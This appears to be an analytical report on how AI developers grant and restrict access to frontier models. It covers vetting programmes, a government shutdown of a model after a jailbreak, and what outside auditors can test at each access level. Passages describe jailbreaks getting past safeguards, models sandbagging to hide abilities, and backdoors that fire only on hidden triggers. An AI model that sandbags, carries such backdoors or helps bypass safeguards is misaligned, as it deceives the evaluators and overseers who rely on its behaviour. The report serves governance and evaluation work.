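| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How restrictions change | Fewer refusals on ordinary models, plus specially trained cyber models | The same model with relaxed safeguards |
| Individuals | Blue, without reduced refusals on the newest models | Defense Access, including Mythos 5.2 |
| Organisations | Blue or Red, with a further check for GPT-6 Cyber | Three tiers, with user limits on the upper two |
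| Login security | Hardware keys for individuals; separate arrangements for organisations | Multi-factor authentication, with stricter rules for higher tiers |
| Data retention | Approval doesn't include an exemption from retention | 30 days by default for Mythos, with some exemptions |
| Security work for customers | Excluded from ordinary Daybreak access; separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |
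| Biology | Selected institutions with service agreements | Life Sciences Verification Program |

In April, OpenAI presented its programme as more open than Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's plans for thousands of users with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

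By November the difference had partly reversed. An independent researcher could apply to use Anthropic's strongest model with relaxed safeguards, while OpenAI kept standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for individual Blue members. Both companies still reserved the most permissive settings for organisations.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

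Neither company lets approved users build freely on the less restricted models. Under Anthropic's rules, a security firm can apply to use Claude on a customer's behalf and deliver a finished report. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

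Data retention is the other important condition. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that automatically checks the data while keeping it on infrastructure the customer controls. Until it is ready, some customers with existing exemptions can use Mythos without Anthropic retaining their data.

OpenAI also treats data retention separately from approval. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber without retention must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

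### How screening errors add up

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. The company's screening rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Applicants | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | About 500 | About 9,490 |

Malicious people made up one in 1,000 applicants but only about one in 9,500 of those admitted. However, about 98% of the people the company rejected were legitimate, because there are so many more legitimate applicants that even a small error rate affects hundreds of them. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that someone is dangerous.

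If rejected applicants could try a second time, with the same odds and independently of the first result, the number of legitimate people shut out would fall from about 500 to 25, while the expected number of malicious people admitted would rise from 1 to 1.9. With ten attempts each, between six and seven of the ten malicious applicants would be expected to get in. Anthropic allows people to reapply after seven days, so it needs to recognise someone who keeps returning with different documents.

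Stolen accounts change the result more. If criminals take over one in 1,000 admitted accounts, they add nine or ten malicious users to the one who passed the screening, which brings the total back to about the number of malicious applicants at the start. A stricter identity check wouldn't help, because the accounts' real owners are legitimate. Hardware keys that prevented 90% of takeovers would leave only about one stolen account.

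Sharing access within an organisation creates a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 of the successful applicants are organisations, and each gives access to 20 employees. If one in 1,000 of those employees is willing to misuse the model, that adds 20 malicious users whom the company never screened individually. Employers' background checks could reduce this number, and Anthropic limits how many people one approval can cover.

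These rates are invented, and the number of malicious users doesn't measure the harm they could do. The one malicious user who passes the checks may be the most dangerous of the ten, since a well-funded group can get better false documents or set up a company that looks legitimate.

### What is known about errors and delays

Neither company has published its approval rate, an estimate of how many legitimate applicants it rejects, or a count of misuse by verified users, so the invented rates can't be replaced with real ones. Anthropic has reported attempts to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes, but that doesn't show how often they succeed.

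Information about waiting times is also limited. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access. OpenAI says the identity check may be quick but gives no time for the full review.

OpenAI has acknowledged a technical problem in its verification process. It fixed the problem, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. This suggests that it had admitted some people without checking them properly, although OpenAI doesn't say how many or whether any misused their access. Legitimate members also lost access, and reapplying didn't guarantee that they would get it back.

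Applicants who fail an identity check may never learn why. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass, but also for legitimate applicants to correct a mistake.

### Privacy and exclusion

Verified users give up more privacy than ordinary customers. They hand over identity documents and sometimes a face photo, and the developer may keep records of their security work, including details of unfixed flaws. A leak of those records could help attackers.

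Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would reduce this risk because customers would hold the data themselves. By default, customers would also carry out any human review, which protects their secrets but makes it easier for a dishonest company to ignore warnings about its own staff.

Feldman and colleagues answer complaints about inconvenience by pointing out that banks check all their customers and still process huge numbers of payments. That is a fair answer for people who can pass the checks, but it doesn't help those who can't. AI companies also ask for more than a bank usually does when they require evidence of professional work.

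A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, even with years of experience. Feldman and colleagues suggest that institutions could sponsor independent biologists, and they treat an institution's refusal as a possible warning sign. But a university might also refuse because it doesn't want the liability. Their argument is stronger in biology, where researchers generally need a laboratory to make what they design, than in cybersecurity, where someone can do important work alone on a laptop.

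Students have similar difficulties because they are still building the record that applications require. A teacher or employer could vouch for them. Anthropic already does something like this for a discounted scientists' subscription, though it carries no special security privileges. Once Anthropic has verified the head of a laboratory, that person can add the lab's researchers.

Location can exclude even qualified people. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. The early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also says that the company considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

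It is reasonable to worry that a government could force an honest applicant to share access. But hospitals and power companies in excluded countries still have to defend themselves against attackers who may be using AI, and an identity check can't solve that problem.

OpenAI argues that objective criteria and automated checks are fairer than having a company choose who deserves protection. But its own criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves room for judgement and probably favours large, well-known defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A public application process gives organisations without such connections a better chance, but nobody can tell how much better unless the companies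 publish their approval rates by type of applicant and country.

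## Who decides who gets access?

OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules for their own access programmes, judge the applications and sell to the people they admit. Critics object that this gives developers too much power. In June 2026 the US government changed who could use both companies' newest models, which tested one of the main answers to that objection.

### Does structured access concentrate power?

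Shevlane sees two worries behind the objection. A company that makes money from access may make bad decisions about who should have it, and it may not have to answer to anyone for them.

He replies first that the company need not have the final say. Governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and they could likewise ban AI developers from offering access that undermines other rules on AI. They could also set standards for which abilities developers offer and to whom, or let independent civil society bodies set them.

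He then questions whether publishing a model spreads power at all, using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A freedom lets someone act as they like, while a power lets them change what other people may do. Anyone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it, but no power over how others use it. For example, they can't stop a stranger from using the same model to make fake pictures of them.

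"Democratising" AI can mean that many people can use it, or that people can decide together how developers design and deploy it. Publishing weights lets many people use a model but undermines collective decisions about it, because these are hard to enforce on everyone who has a copy.

Shevlane also doubts that weaker groups would gain most from unrestricted access. Widely available handcuffs help police officers make arrests, but they don't give anyone else the power to arrest people. Many AI tools similarly favour those who already have legal authority, data or money. An employee can't use the company's surveillance software to monitor the boss. A developer that keeps control of its model could refuse to serve governments that want it for political repression.

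The distinction between freedom and power is a good answer to the claim that open weights put the public in charge of AI. The handcuffs comparison, which Shevlane himself calls crude, is less convincing for general-purpose models, because a small business needs no special authority to benefit from one. It also doesn't show that structured access would spread power any better, since an employer can buy surveillance software that runs through an API.

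The reply also barely covers protection from the provider. Hohfeld also had a term for this protection, "immunity", which means a position that someone else has no power to change. People who hold a copy of the weights have something close to an immunity in practice, because nobody can take the model away from them. API customers don't, so they depend on whatever rules bind the provider. Shevlane described such rules in 2022 as something governments could create, and in 2026 the US government began to create some.

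### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for checking new models. Agencies would use classified tests of the models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

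A developer could ask whether its unfinished model qualified. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company that selects its partners individually could easily overlook such organisations.

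The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model, so developers formally still decided when to release their models and to whom. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. A draft in May had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model.

### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

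On 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to end access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, while its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

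The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order, and felt it had brushed off their concerns. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also feared military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models.

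A source close to Anthropic gave a different account, telling Fox Business that officials first called without details and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic argued in its statement that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts.

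The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the Amazon report showed Fable finding some software flaws and, in one case, writing code to show how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

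Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The jailbreak was probably real but gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

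### The security experts' objections

Two days after the shutdown, Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, they considered Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that the jailbreak only let people check code for security problems, which they did not consider an offensive ability.

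In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos distinguished more sharply between the two models. He said nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and tell it to find every security bug, and that only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations of individual flaws into fully autonomous attacks. This distinction makes the controls on Fable harder to defend, but it supports some caution about Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had given it only to vetted partners.

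Other experts thought the directive would harm American security. Peter Swire, a former adviser to two US presidents, pointed out in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that attackers can reach American networks through a foreign partner. If European banks lose the best defensive tools, American banks become less safe too. Swire also believed the government wanted to block everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the legal tool available.

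He compared the directive with the US restrictions of the early 1990s that treated encryption software as a munition. Companies could use products at home that they could not freely share abroad. The government loosened many of the rules later that decade. Alan Woodward, a security professor at the University of Surrey, feared that the directive would push customers from American suppliers to Chinese ones.

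### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, but Fable was still offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

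The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Sobhan describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

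Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to major new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for testing. The executive order had made cooperation voluntary, but for Anthropic it was now partly a condition of keeping its models on the market.

### OpenAI's government-approved preview

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, led by Sol, on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, OpenAI limited access to about 20 partners, which it did not name publicly.

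OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes these as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that OpenAI simply told officials whom it had chosen, but ABC News reports that the administration approved the partners, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it approved them individually. The Next Web calls this the first American frontier launch with a government-managed access list. A list that needed official approval went considerably further than the executive order, which had offered developers help with choosing partners.

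OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. Sol went on general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director had taken part in the approval process. He called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

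The government also had other dealings with both companies. Altman confirmed that OpenAI and the administration were discussing a possible government stake in the company. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, according to ABC News. Neither fact proves bias, but published criteria would help outsiders check for it.

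### A framework that few people have seen

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

Officials previewed the AI review framework that month to selected technology companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies because everyone else has to guess what the government expects.

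The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued to get them. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

By 13 October the government still had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, which has tested several American models before release.

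On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The government still has some say in who gets access, because it helps review applicants for the highest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

Shevlane's reply relied on rules that the public could see and influence. The US government has shown that it can override developers, but users can't yet find out what standard it applies or use that standard to challenge a decision. Shevlane's example of a developer that refuses to serve a repressive government also becomes less realistic if that government controls the developer's access list.

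### A safety feature and a dependency

The June shutdown showed how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic announced the shutdown on the day it received the directive, even though it described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If someone had found a universal jailbreak that made Fable as dangerous as Mythos, withdrawing it that quickly could have prevented serious harm.

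Nobody could have taken Kimi K2.7 offline in the same way, because its weights were already public. Anthropic's tests suggest that Kimi could do everything described in the Amazon report, so attackers still had a substitute while Fable was offline. A government can easily shut down a hosted model that has strong safeguards, but it can do very little about a model with weak safeguards once the weights are published.

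Customers lost Fable without warning. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to also check for indirect uses, because a sales platform or coding tool might send requests to Fable automatically. Under the directive, a foreign employee who used such a tool might have received a prohibited export. Companies could switch to Opus 4.8, but only after checking that their contracts and data rules allowed it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

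Better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep Fable running for US citizens. But they would also make it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality, and a shutdown that affected only foreigners would probably meet less resistance at home. A customer who wants protection from either a full shutdown or one limited to foreigners needs a second provider or a model on its own hardware.

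### Who else could decide?

Several proposals would take some of these decisions away from individual companies. Toh and Jain compare the first three options in the table, and Shevlane suggests the fourth.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, under its own published framework | Quick | Nobody independent checks the decision |
| Regulators, using thresholds set in law | Legal authority | Slow and imprecise |
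| An independent body that certifies each system | Can examine evidence about the particular system | Depends on new institutions and immature tests |
| A shared platform that hosts many developers' models | The same rules for every model, and less work for small developers | One bad decision, break-in or government order could affect every model |

Anthropic's own proposal covers only jailbreaks. It is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Jailbreaks would be rated on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure.

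A scale like this might have turned the June dispute into a more specific disagreement about evidence. However, the companies writing it would be affected by it, so they have a reason to set a high threshold for government action. A multistakeholder body could include security experts, researchers and user representatives as well as companies. Shevlane allows for this when he suggests that civil society could set the standards. Such a body would still need money, access to confidential test results and a way to make developers follow its decisions.

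Shevlane's shared platform would give decisions about access to people who don't profit from it. A large developer might be reluctant to join because it would have to trust the platform with its weights.

Toh and Jain offer the most detailed plan, the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM). It has three tiers:

1. AI for Learning covers systems with deliberately limited abilities. Anyone could use them anonymously, and developers could publish the weights.
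2. AI for Exploration covers research and business systems below the frontier. Users might have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.
3. Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, and nobody could download the weights publicly.

An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would determine the system's tier. A model with fairly modest capabilities could therefore be in the third tier if it could act for long periods without supervision.

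MAIAM would have changed what happened to Fable, but Fable's users might not have liked the result. Fable is a frontier model, so it would probably belong in the third tier, where a good safety record can improve the terms of access but can't move a system to a lower tier. The public could have used Fable only if the regulator had treated the version with safeguards as a separate, less capable system. Toh and Jain don't discuss that case.

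They acknowledge that their plan would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands and that some developers abroad would publish their weights anyway. They want national safety institutes to run the tiers and an international standards body to publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. But an international body can't easily protect access to a model that runs on one country's servers. Even if an independent board had been running admissions to Fable on 12 June, Anthropic would still have had to obey the Commerce Department's directive.

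## What can outside researchers do at each level of access?

Much of the public evidence in the dispute over Fable came from Anthropic's own tests. Outside researchers can check such results only with the access to the model that a developer gives them, and each level allows some studies and rules out others.

A new model may do badly on a test for a hidden dangerous ability, such as a set of questions about growing viruses, for several reasons. It may lack the knowledge, its safety training may make it refuse, or the evaluators may have written poor questions. It may also be sandbagging, which means scoring below its real ability in a way that conceals it.

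### Black-box access

Researchers with black-box access can ask the model thousands of questions about viruses, rephrase them and try jailbreaks. One detailed, correct answer would prove that the model has the ability. A score far below chance on a multiple-choice test would also be suspicious, since a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

Failing to find a dangerous answer proves much less than finding one. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no dangerous answer, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar prompts would, but they learn almost nothing about other kinds of prompt. For example, a model with a backdoor misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, which random prompts would almost never include.

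Charnock and colleagues suggest making these tests more informative by switching off the filters and providing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. If that version answers the virus questions well, the ordinary version was refusing. If it also does badly, it may lack the knowledge or be sandbagging.

The developer can also show researchers the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This might expose sandbagging, but it isn't a reliable record of the model's reasoning. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models made them.

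### Grey-box access

Researchers with grey-box access can see token probabilities, so they need far fewer samples. Suppose the model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. Researchers would need about 900 sampled answers to estimate that figure to within three percentage points, but they can read it from the token probabilities after one query. This makes it practical to look for weak signs of knowledge across a large set of questions.

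Charnock and colleagues also count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, although Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Researchers could fine-tune the model on a few dozen questions about viruses and test it on different ones. If its score jumped, the model probably contained that knowledge already, because so few examples could hardly cover a whole field. A small rise would be harder to interpret. The experiment would also show what a customer might get from the model through a fine-tuning service.

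### White-box access

White-box access lets researchers read and change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the internals would alter the output. Gradients help them find changes that make a dangerous answer more likely, so they don't have to search for a jailbreak by trial and error. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an open model.

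Researchers can also alter the activations directly instead of searching for a prompt, which may bring out knowledge about viruses that no prompt has elicited. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to check whether the model represents the right answer internally while giving a wrong one.

Casper and colleagues give an example about flattery. If no classifier could tell from a model's internals whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics than a set of sample conversations. The virus test is less clear-cut, since a probe might fail only because it was badly designed.

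The available research methods may limit outside researchers more than their level of access does. AI researchers interviewed for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) thought tools for interpreting a model's internals were at an early stage. One was fairly confident that none could yet support firm claims about safety. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that white-box methods had exposed hidden behaviour in open models, but that no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed model.

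### Documents, data and staff

Casper and colleagues call information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a model "outside-the-box access". In the virus test, training records might show that the developer had removed virology papers, which would make it more likely that the model lacks the knowledge. Old test results might show that an earlier version scored much better. Staff could also share fine-tuning settings that outsiders might need weeks or months to work out.

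Documents don't replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries alone, even if they had the full training dataset. Evaluators also need time to use what they receive, so a thousand pages of records may add little to a one-week test.

Even full access to a model and its development records wouldn't show researchers how people use the model after release. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists access to user logs as an unsolved technical problem, along with privacy-preserving access to training data.

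### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues say that query access alone isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who can only query a model have to guess which queries matter, and they can't test the model separately from its filters. If the developer knows the test questions, it can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. When auditors do find a failure, they learn little about its cause.

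Black-box tests can miss real threats even if most attackers will have only black-box access. Attackers can develop a method on an open model and transfer it to a closed one, use a fine-tuning service, or steal the weights. They also have far more time than an auditor with a few weeks. White-box methods help auditors find in those weeks what attackers might find in a year.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries give direct evidence about the system people will use, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk of leaks than deeper access. Black-box tests can show that a model is dangerous but are weak evidence that it is safe.

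Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Auditors could also write programs using a mock version of the model, then send them to the developer to run on the real one, as Shevlane also proposed. Secure enclaves might eventually offer another way to protect developers' secrets.

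None of these safeguards is perfect. Some calculations that combine weights with activations could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, but sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute.

### What a research API would need

Bucknall and Trager looked at how researchers actually used models in 66 papers on AI safety.

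| Research area | All papers | Open models | API only | Their own organisation's models | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 19 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No alignment or interpretability paper in the sample relied on an API alone. The sample probably overstates the share of research done inside companies, because the search began with papers from five AI organisations. But seven of the 12 researchers interviewed, all mainly at universities, said that access often determined which projects they could pursue.

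Smaller open models weren't always a good substitute. One researcher wanted to study how models keep track of variables such as x and y, which GPT-4 did easily and the open models of the time did badly.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with five additions to an ordinary one:

- **Information about the model**, including its size, its fine-tuning and its training data. One researcher had explained a model's behaviour as a result of training on human feedback, then learned that the model had never had that training.
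- **Token probabilities and control over how the model picks its words**, which help researchers measure its full range of behaviour.
- **Stable versions** that stay available after newer models come out, so that others can repeat an experiment.
- **Fine-tuning**, with a clear account of the method the provider uses.
- **Families of related models**, such as the same model in several sizes or before and after safety training.

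For the virus test, the last item might be the most useful, because researchers could see at which stage of training the score fell. But they might not be able to publish everything they learned. Bucknall and Trager propose sharing sensitive details only with trusted researchers who agree not to pass them on.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for testing models for dangerous abilities. The first combines black-box access with basic information, the second adds token probabilities and fine-tuning, and the third gives access to the model's internals and full records. They think leading developers could provide the second level now with existing safeguards.

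The same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should see governance records and interview staff as well as test models, because a company can have a safe model but poor security, or use a riskier model internally. The best current audits reach only the first of the paper's four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but that isn't yet feasible.

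Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the field growing. But the gap they describe is real, because an auditor in the virus test who takes the company's word that no better version exists can't find out if one does.

### Access in practice

Most outside researchers still use ordinary products. OpenAI has offered subsidised API use, but a doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that large experiments could still be expensive. Companies have also invited outsiders to look for harmful behaviour before launch. Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that, as far as was publicly known, companies gave these outsiders black-box access and limited documents.

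Government institutes have had more access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, details of how these worked and lists of known weaknesses. The institutes could then look for specific flaws instead of guessing how the safeguards operated.

In an early 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Such access matters because staff may use a model for months before anyone outside can test it. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between insiders and outsiders could widen, leaving outside safety researchers with much weaker tools for their own work.

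On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR staff received company computers and workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), they can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

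OpenAI followed in mid-November. In its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope.

### Who can publish, and who can redact?

OpenAI could block its GPT-2 partners' papers on safety grounds. Recent agreements usually let evaluators publish their conclusions but give the company control over confidential details.

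| Arrangement | Evaluators' rights | Company's rights |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Write the public report without company editing | Approve which non-public evidence appears |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Publish, and disclose whether findings depend on redacted material | Require redactions, but not veto a report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Publish independently | Redact confidential information and request delays |

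The terms of the pilot come from METR's posts, collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

Redactions can be minor. METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what was redacted from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced under the Anthropic arrangement, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

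METR's access to documents was still valuable. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, the company called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

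In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgment nobody could have reached by querying Claude.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing evaluators' verdicts isn't enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better ones. This argument is weaker for the virus test, where publishing the questions and answers in full could help someone grow a virus, and stronger for a company's research speed, where much of the reason for secrecy is commercial.

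Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees (which METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR's willingness to disagree in print with Anthropic's risk report suggests that it has some independence. But unlike a bank with its regulator, Anthropic can send METR away after an unwelcome finding.

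### Choosing researchers and protecting them

A developer that picks its own evaluators can avoid its harshest critics. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the developer's research could decide which projects get access. Each project would receive only the access it needed, with the most sensitive kinds reserved for more trusted researchers. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) similarly recommends a programme run by an independent intermediary.

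Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models and own no shares in the company. Solaiman also says that tests need to be repeatable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability gives outsiders one way to judge a result even if they had no say in choosing the evaluators.

Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models. Attackers still stole one of its API keys in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but calls both incidents near-misses. Developers therefore have a security reason to limit access, as well as a commercial one.

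When researchers without an agreement test a model for dangerous abilities, their work looks much like misuse. Someone who sends hundreds of questions about viruses through an ordinary account may lose it, and may have to pay for blocked requests. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warns that researchers could face legal claims for breaking a company's terms or getting around its controls.

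A safe harbour would protect researchers who followed agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately first. Several people and organisations proposed one in comments to NTIA. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging policymakers and developers to introduce safe harbours for good-faith testing that follows established best practices.

A promise not to sue would only partly solve the problem, because a provider could still stop a study by closing the researcher's account. This protection would matter most to researchers whom no company has chosen, and least to embedded evaluators, whose contracts already permit their work.

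### What the EU's code of practice requires

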